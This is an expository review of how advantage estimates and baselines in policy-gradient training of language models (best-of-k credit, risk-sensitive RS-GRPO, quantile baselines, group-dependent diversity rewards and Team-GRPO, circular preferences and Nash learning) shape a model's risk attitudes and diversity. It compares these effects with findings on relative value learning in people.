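To train for the best of k attempts, a program has to decide how much credit each answer deserves. Giving every answer the group's maximum reward reinforces bad answers that happened to be sampled beside a good one, which Zhang and colleagues call hitchhiking. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, compare the expected maximum of sets that include the answer with that of sets that leave it out. For the best of two, with four sampled answers, this gives:

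| Reward | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO advantage | 0.53 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.40 |
| Best-of-two advantage | 0.43 | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.17 |

The second-best answer now gets a negative advantage, and the worst is penalized no more than the third-best. Lowering the worst reward from 0.2 to −4 would not change any of the best-of-two advantages, because the worst of the four answers is never the better one in a pair. An agent trained this way has no reason to avoid disastrous attempts as long as another attempt goes well.

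The height of the baseline still matters here. An earlier method by Walder and Karkhanis credits an answer with its margin over the best of the others, or with zero if it doesn't beat them. Its advantages are never negative, a pattern that produces committal behaviour. Takashiro and colleagues' baseline makes the advantages in each group sum to zero without changing the objective. On five sets of mathematics problems, this raised the chance of at least one right answer in 256 attempts by 5.2 percent for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and by 2.4 percent for a smaller Llama model.

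Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use a smoother objective that lies between the average and the maximum:

(1/β) log E[e^(βr)]

Here β controls how much risk the agent seeks. When β is near zero, the objective is close to the average reward. A large positive β brings it close to the maximum reward, and a negative β makes the agent cautious. With β = 2, an even chance of getting 1 or 0 is valued the same as a certain 0.72. In a bandit with 100 arms, an agent that started out concentrated on an arm worth 0.6 stayed there when β was below 4 and found the arm worth 1 when β was 4 or more.

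They then trained language models on mathematics with β = 2, calling the method RS-GRPO. The table gives the average scores of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on six problem sets.

| Training | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 30.5% |
| GRPO (without the division) | 21.4% | 37.5% |
| Walder and Karkhanis's method | 16.7% | 36.6% |
| RS-GRPO | 21.3% | 42.0% |

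This model gained over many attempts with almost no loss on a single attempt, and some of the other models improved on both. Performance on easy questions fell slightly. With a 7-billion-parameter model, 3 percent of the questions mastered under GRPO were answered slightly unreliably under RS-GRPO, while 1 percent moved the other way. Jiang and colleagues attribute the poor single-attempt score of Walder and Karkhanis's method to its lack of negative advantages.

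### Is this risk-seeking?

"Risk-seeking" is a misleading name for what these methods do with right-or-wrong rewards. If a model solves a question with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its gradient is

k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p

On any one question, training on pass@k pushes the model in the same direction as training for a single attempt, but with a different weight. With k = 8, a question the model solves 10 percent of the time has a weight of 3.8, one it solves half the time has 0.06, and one it solves 90 percent of the time has practically none. Training therefore emphasises hard questions and neglects easy ones. Across questions, the objective even favours the safer option of spreading success evenly. Solving each of two questions half the time gives an average pass@2 of 75 percent, while always solving one and never the other gives 50 percent.

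*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains why training for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, can make single attempts worse. The model uses the same network weights for every question, so an update that helps on one can hurt on another. Suppose an update raises success on a hard question from 10 to 11 percent and lowers it on an easy one from 90 to 88. The average success rate falls from 50 to 49.5 percent, but average pass@8 rises from 78 to 80 percent, so training for pass@8 would favor the update. Training for pass@k puts more emphasis on hard questions, which lowers single-attempt success only if improving on them interferes with the rest.

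The same caution applies to quantile baselines for language models. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the group mean with a quantile, usually at the 0.4 level. When rewards are either 0 or 1, the quantile is too. If up to 60 percent of the answers are right, the baseline is 0, so right answers get a positive advantage and wrong ones get zero. If more are right, the baseline is 1, so only wrong answers get a nonzero advantage. About 80 percent of all answers get an advantage of zero.

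This method determines whether the model learns from its successes or its failures on a question, rather than pursuing the upper tail as Petersen and colleagues' method does. The results fit that reading. Training for the best of many attempts would tend to raise the chance of success within many attempts but not accuracy on one. On the 2024 AIME, this method instead raised Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy on one attempt from 39.7 to 48.2 percent and left the chance of success within 16 attempts almost unchanged, at 71.6 percent compared with 71.2.

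### Learning to avoid risk

In people and animals, unlucky results can produce caution without any dislike of risk. Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids even cold ones. A learner who has bad luck with an option stops choosing it and so never finds out that it was better than it seemed. After good luck, the learner keeps choosing the option, sees its true average and corrects the overestimate.

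Suppose an agent remembers the average payoff of the fair gamble and keeps gambling as long as that average is at least 0.5, the value of the sure option. Half of these agents lose the first time and never gamble again. About 75 percent stop within 10 tries, about 92 percent within 100, and all of them eventually. An observer would call them risk-averse, although the two options are worth the same and each agent always takes the one with the higher recorded average.

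Denrell and March found that slower or less precise learning weakens the hot stove effect, because the learner keeps trying options that look bad. REINFORCE is inherently imprecise in this way. After a loss, the agent gambles less often but doesn't stop, and its average update is still zero, so its log-odds of gambling, averaged over many runs, stay where they started. In natural policy gradient, a low baseline can bring back something like the hot stove effect, but the agent may get stuck on either option.

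March had already argued, in *Learning to Be Risk Averse* (1996), that experience could produce the reflection effect, the human tendency to avoid risk among gains and seek it among losses. In March's simulations, simple learning rules led to caution when payoffs were gains and, at least for a while, to gambling when they were losses. For example, under a rule of this general kind, each unit of gain might close 20 percent of the gap between an action's current probability and certainty. A gain of 2 then closes 36 percent, because the second unit closes 20 percent of the gap that remains. An even chance of gaining 2 or nothing closes 18 percent on average, so a sure gain of 1 is reinforced more strongly. If each unit of loss cuts the action's probability by 20 percent, the same arithmetic means that a sure loss of 1 lowers the action's probability more, on average, than an even chance of losing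 2 or nothing.

March's explanation places the curve in the learning rule rather than in the person's taste. REINFORCE has no such curve, since doubling an advantage doubles the update. March's explanation also assumes that Kahneman and Tversky's respondents brought habits from earlier experience, because they chose only once, from written descriptions.

People who learn from experience can resemble an agent trained only on the signs of its advantages. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues (2004) offered people a sure 3 or an 80 percent chance of 4. The gamble was chosen by 36 percent of those who were told the odds and 88 percent of those who had to discover them by drawing samples. Small samples explain part of the difference, since someone who draws only a few times may never see the gamble fail. Small training groups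 can miss rare disasters for the same reason.

### When falling short makes gambling sensible

Bumblebees tend to prefer flowers with a constant amount of nectar to flowers whose nectar varies around the same average. Yael Niv and colleagues (2002) evolved learning rules for simulated bees and found that this caution can arise from the learning process itself. In a 1980 experiment, Thomas Caraco and colleagues found that yellow-eyed juncos, small North American birds, preferred a constant number of seeds when they were getting enough food and a variable number when they were not. If the constant number is too small for a bird to survive the night, only the variable option gives it a chance.

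A threshold is enough to explain the birds' behaviour, without any taste for risk. A threshold can also lead an agent trained on plain expected reward to take risks. Suppose a grader gives 1 to a program that passes every test and 0 to any other. A safe program that always passes nine tests out of ten scores 0, while a risky one that passes all ten a fifth of the time and none otherwise averages 0.2. Training will favour the risky program with any valid baseline. A model that prefers long shots on tasks it mostly fails might therefore have learned this preference from its grader.

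Firms show a similar pattern, which is harder to interpret. Avi Fiegenbaum and Howard Thomas (1988) found that among firms earning less than the typical return in their industry, those with lower returns also had more variable returns. Among firms earning more than that, the relation reversed. A common explanation is that managers who miss their aspiration level take risks to reach it. But firms in trouble also change what they do more often, and change is risky. Part of the pattern may be statistical, since one disastrous year both lowers a firm's average return and makes its returns more variable.

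Learning alone can make people avoid risk after bad luck, neglect rare events, and perhaps treat gains and losses differently. A threshold can make gambling sensible for anyone below it. Neither explains well why a person would reverse a choice when the same final outcomes are redescribed as losses. That reversal seems to need either a reference point at the moment of choice or a habit tied to the words. A language model could have such a habit without any reinforcement, because it learned from text that people wrote.

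### What tests of language models have found

*Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) measured the risk preferences of 54 language models and 547 people using questionnaires, choices between lotteries and sure payments, and real dilemmas such as whether to change careers. The 29 models whose answers were competent and consistent enough to interpret were slightly more cautious than the people.

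When the stakes were 10 dollars, models often treated a lottery as a maths problem and chose the option with the higher average payout. Differences between models appeared only with prizes of 1,000 dollars or more. A model's tolerance for risk can apparently also vary with the kind of test. Most of Anthropic's models, for example, were relatively tolerant of risk on the questionnaire but relatively cautious with large lotteries. Questionnaire scores predicted how risky a model's advice was, but lottery choices did not, so an experiment that used only lotteries might miss a change in the advice a model gives.

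Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, come closer to comparing models before and after reinforcement. They gave several models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, on which a higher score means more willingness to take risks. They also checked how well any standard utility theory could predict each model's choices between lotteries.

| Model | Risk tolerance | Choices the best theory predicted |
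|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before instruction tuning | 27.8 | 70% |
| The same model after it | 25.6 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before instruction tuning | 26.9 | 75% |
| The same model after it | 22.7 | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 60% |

Both models became a little more cautious and more consistent, though all five scores fall in the test's "average" band. These results don't support the worry that training makes models reckless. But instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, so the change may have nothing to do with advantages. The DeepSeek model is also a poor test of reinforcement, because it learned by imitating answers from a larger model that had been trained by reinforcement.

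Models' attitudes to risk may come mostly from sources other than relative advantages. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) suggests human feedback and human writing about decisions as sources. Developers can also deliberately train a model to have a particular attitude. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), training models on written descriptions of a cautious, neutral or adventurous character changed their answers about risk far more than the comparison methods did.

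None of these studies compares copies of one model that differ only in the baseline, the group size or whether advantages are divided by the spread of rewards. An experiment that did so would train the copies on lopsided gambles with graded rewards, then offer them unfamiliar gambles. The nearest evidence is Bereket and Leskovec's gene experiment, where overconfidence carried over to new genes. A habit of taking small, frequent wins might carry over to new choices in the same way.

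## Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

Subtracting a group mean leaves the training objective unchanged only if each answer's reward depends on that answer alone. Some newer rewards break this condition by design. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, so developers have begun to reward answers for differing from the others in their group. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), for example, counts how many stories in the group share a story's genre, style or tone. Other rewards go to answers that win comparisons with others in the group.

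In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues proved that subtracting the group mean from such rewards changes what training optimizes, even without dividing by the spread.

### An answer's effect on its groupmates

Suppose the designer wants the average reward of a group of K answers, J, to be as high as possible. An answer y contributes its own reward and also affects the rewards of the others. Let own(y) be the reward that y can expect for itself, and let others(y) be the total reward that the other K − 1 answers can expect when y is in the group. Making y more likely changes both, so

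∇J = E[(own(y) + others(y)) ∇ log π(y)]

Averaged over the groups in which y might appear, its RLOO advantage is own(y) − others(y)/(K − 1), so the average update is

E[(own(y) − others(y)/(K − 1)) ∇ log π(y)]

Subtracting the group mean, as GRPO does, gives the same update multiplied by (K − 1)/K. With an ordinary reward, others(y) is the same for every y and drops out. With a group-dependent reward, it stays and has a weight of −1/(K − 1) when it should have a weight of +1. All else equal, the update therefore favors answers that lower their groupmates' rewards over answers that raise them. With a baseline that doesn't come from the group, the weight would be 0.

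Gao and colleagues describe the result as a tournament in which each answer's payoff is its own reward minus the average of its rivals' rewards. The payoffs sum to zero, so the group can't gain as a whole. Biologists know of a similar effect in small populations, where selection can favour harming rivals because success depends on outdoing them.

### Two good answers, or one good answer twice

The effect is easiest to see with two answers per question. Suppose the reward is quality × (1 + 2d), where d is 0 if the two answers are alike and 1 if they are completely different.

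| Pair of answers | Rewards | GRPO advantages (no division) |
|---|---|---|
| Different, quality 0.8 and 0.8 | 2.4 and 2.4 | 0 and 0 |
| The same answer twice, quality 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 and 0 |
| Different, quality 0.9 and 0.7 | 2.7 and 2.1 | +0.3 and −0.3 |
| Alike, quality 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.7 | +0.1 and −0.1 |

Two different, equally good answers earn three times as much as two copies of one of them, but the advantages in both pairs are zero. The bonus raises both rewards in a pair equally, so it disappears when the program subtracts their mean. When the answers differ in quality, the bonus triples the push towards the better one in the more varied pair. A larger bonus therefore makes the model converge faster on the answer it favours.

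Larger groups let part of the bonus through. Suppose each answer gets a bonus for its average difference from its K − 1 groupmates. Being different raises an answer's own bonus and, since difference is mutual, raises the others' bonuses by the same total amount. The true gradient counts both effects, for a weight of 2. GRPO's weight is 1 − 1/(K − 1), so the share that survives is

(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

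The share that survives is 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight. It is always below one half, the share that survives with a baseline from outside the group.

A designer could make up for this by tripling the bonus in groups of four, or multiplying it by 7/3 in groups of eight. No multiplier works in groups of two. According to Gao and colleagues, none works exactly at any size when the reward is a graded quality score multiplied by difference. In their calculations for that case, the best multiplier achieved 11 percent of the best possible objective with two answers, 89 percent with four and 96 percent with eight, so the practical loss is mostly in small groups.

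### Crediting an answer with what it adds

Their correction, Team-GRPO, compares the group's total reward with what it would have been without the answer. If R(G) is the total for the whole group and R(G without y) is the total after recalculating every reward as if y had never been there, the advantage of y is

R(G) − K/(K − 1) × R(G without y)

The factor K/(K − 1) adjusts for the smaller group. The subtracted term doesn't depend on y, so on average it cancels and the update follows ∇J.

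Suppose a group has three copies of a common answer, each of quality 3, and one unusual answer of quality 2. Each answer also earns a bonus equal to the share of its groupmates that differ from it. The common answers then earn 3.33 each and the unusual one earns 3, for a total of 13. Replacing the unusual answer with a fourth copy of the common one would lower the total to 12. GRPO nevertheless gives the unusual answer an advantage of −0.25 and each common one +0.08, while Team-GRPO gives the unusual answer +1 and each common one −0.33.

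When the reward comes from comparing pairs, the correction needs only some extra arithmetic, because the program has already made the comparisons. If a judge scores the group as a whole, the program has to call the judge K more times. The corrected updates are also noisier. In the paper's calculations, their variance is 1.1 to 2.1 times that of RLOO for groups of four or more, and about five times for groups of three. In a group of two, removing one answer leaves nothing to compare the other with, so the program has to estimate the baseline from the remaining answer and the rest of the batch.

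### Where training ended up

Gao and colleagues tested the theory on the model Qwen3.5-9B. The model chose one of four options, worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and received a bonus of up to 1 for differing from the rest of its group. Because the answer was a single letter, the researchers could read the policy directly from the model's probabilities.

| Training | Predicted shares of the four options | Shares after training |
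|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 100, 0, 0, 0% | 100, 0, 0, 0% |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 87.5, 12.5, 0, 0% | 87.8, 12.2, 0, 0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 79.2, 20.8, 0, 0% | 79.7, 20.3, 0, 0% |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 53.7, 28.7, 13.8, 3.7% | 54.1, 28.5, 13.6, 3.8% |

In each of the 12 runs for which a formula predicted the shares, the predicted and actual shares differed by at most 1.8 percentage points in total. That is unusually good agreement for a theory of language model training, though the task was built to fit the theory.

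A more realistic test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with answers from people in many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so that its mix of answers over many attempts would match the country's. The reward for an answer was twice its share among real respondents, minus the fraction of groupmates that gave the same answer. The table shows where training should settle in theory if 60 percent of a country said yes to a yes-or-no question, and the error the researchers measured on 510 new questions. The error is the sum of squared differences between the model's shares and the real ones.

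| Training | Predicted share of "yes" (real share 60%) | Measured error |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.20 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 100% | 0.49 |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 80% | 0.18 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 73% | 0.18 |
| Baseline from outside the group | 70% | 0.13 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 60% | 0.08 |

With two answers per question, the penalty for agreeing is the same for both, so it cancels and leaves only the reward for popular answers. The trained model gave the same answer at least 90 percent of the time on 97 percent of the test items. Dividing by the spread made no real difference, because with two answers it keeps only the sign of the advantage.

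In open-ended writing, the loss of variety came with better individual answers. The researchers trained the model on quality multiplied by difference, then sampled ten answers to each of 400 prompts.

| Training | Distinct answers out of ten | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, groups of 2 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
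| Team-GRPO, groups of 8 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

When the researchers asked for a random prime number below 50, the model trained with GRPO in groups of two output 23 in seven of ten attempts. A developer who only checked answers one at a time would have preferred that model.

Team-GRPO is the right correction only if the designer cares about the group as a whole. A user who reads only one answer might be better served by GRPO, whose answers are higher in quality. The correction also makes little difference when the diversity bonus is small, and even a weakened bonus can be useful. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), which introduced the quality-times-difference reward, compared it with plain GRPO on competition mathematics. The new reward raised single-attempt accuracy by 3.5 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter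 one, and it raised the chance of success within 128 attempts by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively.

Other researchers have found ways to keep the bias small. In *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026), the reward doubles the penalty for agreeing with groupmates, which makes up for the missing effect on the others. Subtracting the group mean then adds only a slight push towards fewer answers, and in groups of 64 it moves the end point by at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Comparing Each Generation with Independent Siblings Gives Video World Model Post-Training* (Li, Jia and Chen, 2026) uses a similar reward to train video models to show each possible outcome of a scene, such as when a falling object lands, as often as it really happens. With eight videos per scene, using the group mean as the baseline barely changed the measured error, from 0.241 to 0.243. Dividing by the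 spread as well raised it to about 0.3, close to the 0.329 of a method with no reward for variety.

### Updates that follow no objective

Two answers can both be rewarded for differing from each other, but when they are compared, one's gain is the other's loss. If each answer's reward is its win rate against the rest of its group, the group's average reward is always one half. The true gradient of J is then zero, so Team-GRPO, which follows that gradient, would learn nothing from the comparisons. GRPO does learn from them, and gives them K/(K − 1) times the weight they would have with a baseline from outside the group.

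That can be what the designer wants, since it moves the model towards answers that win. But Gao and colleagues proved that when a reward contains a one-sided part of this kind, GRPO's average update is in general not the gradient of any function of the policy, so there is no objective that the training optimizes. The group mean is only part of the reason, because the same is true with a baseline from outside the group.

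Suppose a model can answer in three styles, and the grader prefers paper to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors. If r, p and s are the probabilities of the three styles, rock's expected win rate (counting ties as half) exceeds the average by (s − p)/2, paper's by (r − s)/2 and scissors' by (p − r)/2. Apart from a constant factor, these are the average advantages:

| Policy (rock, paper, scissors) | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
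|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 25, 25% | 0 | +0.125 | −0.125 |
| 25, 50, 25% | −0.125 | 0 | +0.125 |
| 25, 25, 50% | +0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, a model that favours rock learns to favour paper, then scissors, then rock again. Training therefore cannot be steadily increasing a quantity determined by the policy, because that quantity would return to its earlier value whenever the policy did.

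With natural policy gradient, each style's probability grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its advantage. The three advantages always sum to zero, so with very small steps the product r × p × s stays constant and the policy moves in a closed loop. With larger steps, the product shrinks every time and the policy spirals outward until it uses almost only one style at a time. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved a general version of the small-step result for learners in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. If the balanced solution mixes all the options, almost every path repeatedly returns close to its starting point, although its average over time approaches the balanced solution.

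### Are preferences really circular?

A group can have circular preferences even if each person is consistent. If one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that averaging annotators' judgements can produce such a cycle. A single grader with several criteria can also produce one if each answer beats the next on a different criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness.

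Language models used as graders are also inconsistent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to compare pairs of jokes, cities, isotopes and people in moral dilemmas. Random noise around a single ranking couldn't explain the answers. In one dilemma about whom to sacrifice, a model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The statistical test also counts milder inconsistencies, so it doesn't show how common cycles like this one are.

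*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's judgements became less consistent as the models it compared became closer in quality. Answers in a training group all come from the same model, so they may be especially likely to produce cycles. A cycle matters less if another answer beats every answer in it, because training can then settle on that answer.

### Aiming for a policy that nothing beats

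One response to circular preferences is to train toward a target that doesn't require a ranking. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) proposed looking for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. If three styles beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors, that policy uses each style a third of the time.

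In their example, three types of people have conflicting preferences about three answers. If the types make up 30, 35 and 35 percent of the population, the equilibrium policy gives the answers 35, 35 and 30 percent of the time. A model trained on a single score for each answer would always give the same answer, and a slight change in the population could switch it to another.

Training toward an equilibrium doesn't guarantee reaching it. In several methods, only the average of all the policies produced during training approaches the equilibrium, and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) notes that storing and running every past version of a language model is impractical. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) showed that some existing methods never settle in a game with three options. Others penalize drift from the starting model, so they settle on a compromise between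 that model and the equilibrium. The COMAL method solves the game with the drift penalty, makes the solution the new reference model and repeats. Liu and colleagues proved that the policy itself then converges, provided that the method solves each step exactly.

Repeated training on a model's own answers can also go wrong in the opposite way. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proved that with large updates and samples mostly from the current policy, a common preference-based method can oscillate when preferences are circular. It can also collapse onto a few answers when preferences follow a strong, consistent ranking. Smaller updates, or more data from outside the current policy, can prevent both.

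Short training runs may end before any cycle becomes visible. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of a practical method based on the Nash approach, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7 to 45.3 percent. The theory's guarantees don't apply to the practical version, each result comes from a single run, and GPT-4o was both the teacher and the judge. If preferences among good answers were circular, stopping such a run slightly earlier or later could leave the model with a different favourite style, which it would keep after training.

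## Preferences learned in one context and carried to another

An agent's preferences can become inconsistent even if no grader ever gives it circular comparisons. An agent that stores only how each option compared with the one it was originally paired with may choose an option worth 3 over one worth 9, because the first was paired with something worse and the second with something better. People sometimes make choices like this.

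### Learning in pairs, then changing partners

The standard experiment has two phases. In the first, people learn about several pairs of symbols in one session by choosing repeatedly between the two symbols in each pair. Each symbol gives a reward with a fixed probability, which people have to discover by trial and error. In the second phase, the experimenter offers the same symbols in new pairs. Someone who has learned what reward to expect from each symbol should choose well straight away.

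In *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham (2017) ran three experiments of this kind, with 30, 24 and 21 participants. After every choice, participants saw whether the symbol they chose was rewarded and whether the other would have been. The table shows each symbol's chance of reward and what participants did when a new pair first appeared.

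| Pairs in the first phase | New choice | First response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or 0.5; 0.5 or 0.3 | 0.7 or 0.5 (the better of each pair) | No clear preference |
| 0.8 or 0.2; 0.8 or 0.6 | The two 0.8 symbols | Preferred the one learned beside 0.2 |
| 0.6 or 0.1; 0.8 or 0.7 | 0.6 or 0.8 | Preferred 0.6 |

All three results make sense if people learned the difference between each symbol and its partner. In the last row, the 0.6 symbol exceeded its partner by 0.5, while the 0.8 symbol exceeded its partner by only 0.1. Klein and colleagues compare this to someone who usually eats in mediocre restaurants. This person prefers a familiar middling wine that has always appeared beside worse ones to a better wine that has always appeared beside other good ones.

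Participants still received feedback in the second phase and mostly corrected their errors within a few trials. The first choice is the informative one, because nobody had yet learned anything about the new pair. A model that learned the difference within each pair assigned an average probability of about 0.62 to the choices people made, compared with 0.43 for a model that learned each symbol's own payoff. Brain scans in the second experiment also supported the difference model. Activity in the striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, tracked the error in the expected difference, and the researchers found no region that seemed to be learning both payoffs separately.

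### Subtracting what a setting usually pays

Stefano Palminteri and colleagues had proposed a slightly different rule in 2015. The agent keeps an average V for each setting and a value Q for each option:

V ← V + α₁ (average outcome on this trial − V)

Q ← Q + α₂ (r − V − Q)

V works like a running-average baseline, kept separately for each setting. Unlike in REINFORCE, the agent stores an option's payoff relative to this baseline as Q and uses Q to make later choices. Q settles at the option's average payoff minus the average payoff of its setting.

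A relative baseline lets the agent learn from losses it avoids. Suppose one symbol loses €1 in 25 percent of trials and its partner loses €1 in 75 percent. Avoiding a loss yields 0, which is no reward in absolute terms, so in theory people should learn to avoid losses less efficiently than they learn to seek gains. In these experiments they learn both equally well. The baseline explains why. Once the baseline V has fallen to −0.5, an outcome of 0 counts as +0.5, the same as winning €1 in a setting that pays €0.50 on average.

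The cost appears when the settings mix.

| Symbol | Average payoff | Average of its pair | Stored value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins €1 in 75% of trials | +0.75 | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| Wins €1 in 25% of trials | +0.25 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| Loses €1 in 25% of trials | −0.25 | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| Loses €1 in 75% of trials | −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

An agent with these stored values prefers a symbol that loses 25 cents on average to one that wins 25 cents. Lebreton, Bacily and colleagues (2019), in *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning*, found this reversal in two experiments with 18 people each. When people had seen the outcomes of both symbols during learning, they later chose the small-loss symbol in 59.5 and 67.3 percent of its appearances across the two experiments, and the small-gain symbol in 38.9 and 28.4 percent.

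Lebreton and colleagues also asked people how sure they were of each choice. People avoided losses as successfully as they sought gains, but they were less confident when avoiding losses. In the second experiment, which paid them for reporting their confidence accurately, their confidence was 77 percent for avoiding losses and 85 percent for seeking gains. In the researchers' model, V, the estimate of how good a setting is, accounts for the gap. This suggests that people keep track of how good a setting is but fail to add it back when they compare options from different settings.

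### How far people go

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) also varied the stakes in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, a study of 60 people. Some pairs of symbols involved €1 and others 10 cents. In the second phase, people chose the better symbol of the 10-cent pair, worth 7.5 cents on average, in 71 percent of its appearances, but chose the worse symbol of the €1 pair, worth 25 cents, in only 41 percent.

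Subtracting V is enough to produce that reversal. But people also learned the 10-cent pairs nearly as well as the €1 pairs, with a gap of 5 to 10 percentage points, which suggests that they also scale up small payoffs. The best model gave each person a weight between 0 (payoffs as they are) and 1 (payoffs fully rescaled to their setting), and the average weight was about 0.5. The average was higher in the experiment where people sometimes saw what the other symbol would have paid. People with higher weights did better on the 10-cent pairs in the first phase but worse in the second phase.

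Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, repeated a version of this with 561 people in 11 countries, including Argentina, India, Iran, Japan, Morocco and the United States. ("WEIRD" is psychologists' shorthand for the Western, educated populations that most experiments draw on.) In one pair of options, one gave 10 points with a probability of 75 percent and the other gave 10 points with a probability of 25 percent. Another pair had the same probabilities but gave 1 point. The researchers also gave participants the same choices again with the options openly described.

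| Choice (average points) | Chose the better option after learning by experience | Chose the better option from a description |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5 or 0.25 | 70% | 90% |
| 7.5 or 0.75 | 56% | 90% |
| 2.5 or 0.75 | 33% | 60% |

In the last row, people chose an option worth less than a third as much as the alternative two thirds of the time. In the second row, they hardly distinguished 7.5 from 0.75, each of which had been the better option in its pair. A dislike of risk does not seem to explain the last row. The option worth 2.5 usually pays nothing, but most people took it once they knew the odds. The reversal appeared in every country, whereas attitudes to the gambles with stated odds varied.

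### Which formula fits

Researchers disagree about how people rescale. Bavard and Palminteri (2023), in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, compared two formulas:

Range normalization: (r − lowest reward) / (highest reward − lowest reward)

Divisive normalization: r / (sum of all the rewards on offer)

The two formulas differ in how they handle added options. When one option gives 50 points and another gives 14, the first formula assigns the 50-point option a value of 1 and the second assigns it 0.78. Adding a third option that gives 32 points leaves the first value at 1 but lowers the second to 0.52.

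In eight experiments with a total of 500 people, the results contradicted the divisive formula. Adding a third option didn't make the best one less attractive, and if anything made it more attractive. Range normalization fit better, but not exactly. It values an option that pays 32 exactly halfway between options that pay 14 and 50, while people valued such middle options barely more than the worst. Making people try the middle options more often didn't change this, so they weren't simply ignoring them. Bavard and Palminteri conclude that the range formula should be curved to lower the values in the middle.

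With two options, range normalization always gives 1 and 0, so it discards the size of the gap between the rewards. GRPO's division by the spread does the same in a group of two.

### Other explanations

Klein and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for the reversals and found support for neither. The first was habit: people choose the better symbol of a pair more often, so they might later favour it for that reason alone. But the number of earlier choices didn't predict the bias. The second was that people track each symbol's own payoff but attend less to the symbol they didn't choose. Simulated learners that worked this way didn't reproduce people's choices.

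Barakchian, Vahabie and Nili Ahmadabadi (2022), in *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning*, offer a rival account that doesn't require people to compare two outcomes. A good result raises the value of the option that produced it and lowers the value of the option the person passed over. They gave 77 people two options that each paid 64 on average, one paired with an option paying 54 and the other with one paying 44. About 65 percent later preferred the option that had been paired with the 44, even in the group that had seen only the results of its own choices. The evidence is thin, since the preference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted all four repeats of the question, and people gave the two options similar values when asked for numbers.

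Two other replies question whether rescaling is a fixed feature of the mind. Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins argued in 2023 that people reward themselves for reaching a goal, such as picking the best option available, and that this explains the data at least as well as range normalization does. Keno Juechems and colleagues (2022) found that participants who were told to expect choices across settings learned values closer to the true payoffs than participants who had the same experience without that expectation. This suggests that relative learning is partly a sensible way to save effort when people expect the pairs never to mix.

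### Would a policy do the same?

Klein and colleagues rejected policy-gradient learning, the family that includes REINFORCE, as an account of their participants' behavior. They reasoned that a policy learner would need a new policy for a new pair and should therefore start at chance, but the participants didn't.

That is true of an agent with a separate policy for every pair, but not of one that keeps a single score per option and uses it in every pair. If the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their scores, and all scores start at 0, each REINFORCE update raises one score in the pair by as much as it lowers the other. This is close to Barakchian and colleagues' rule for people.

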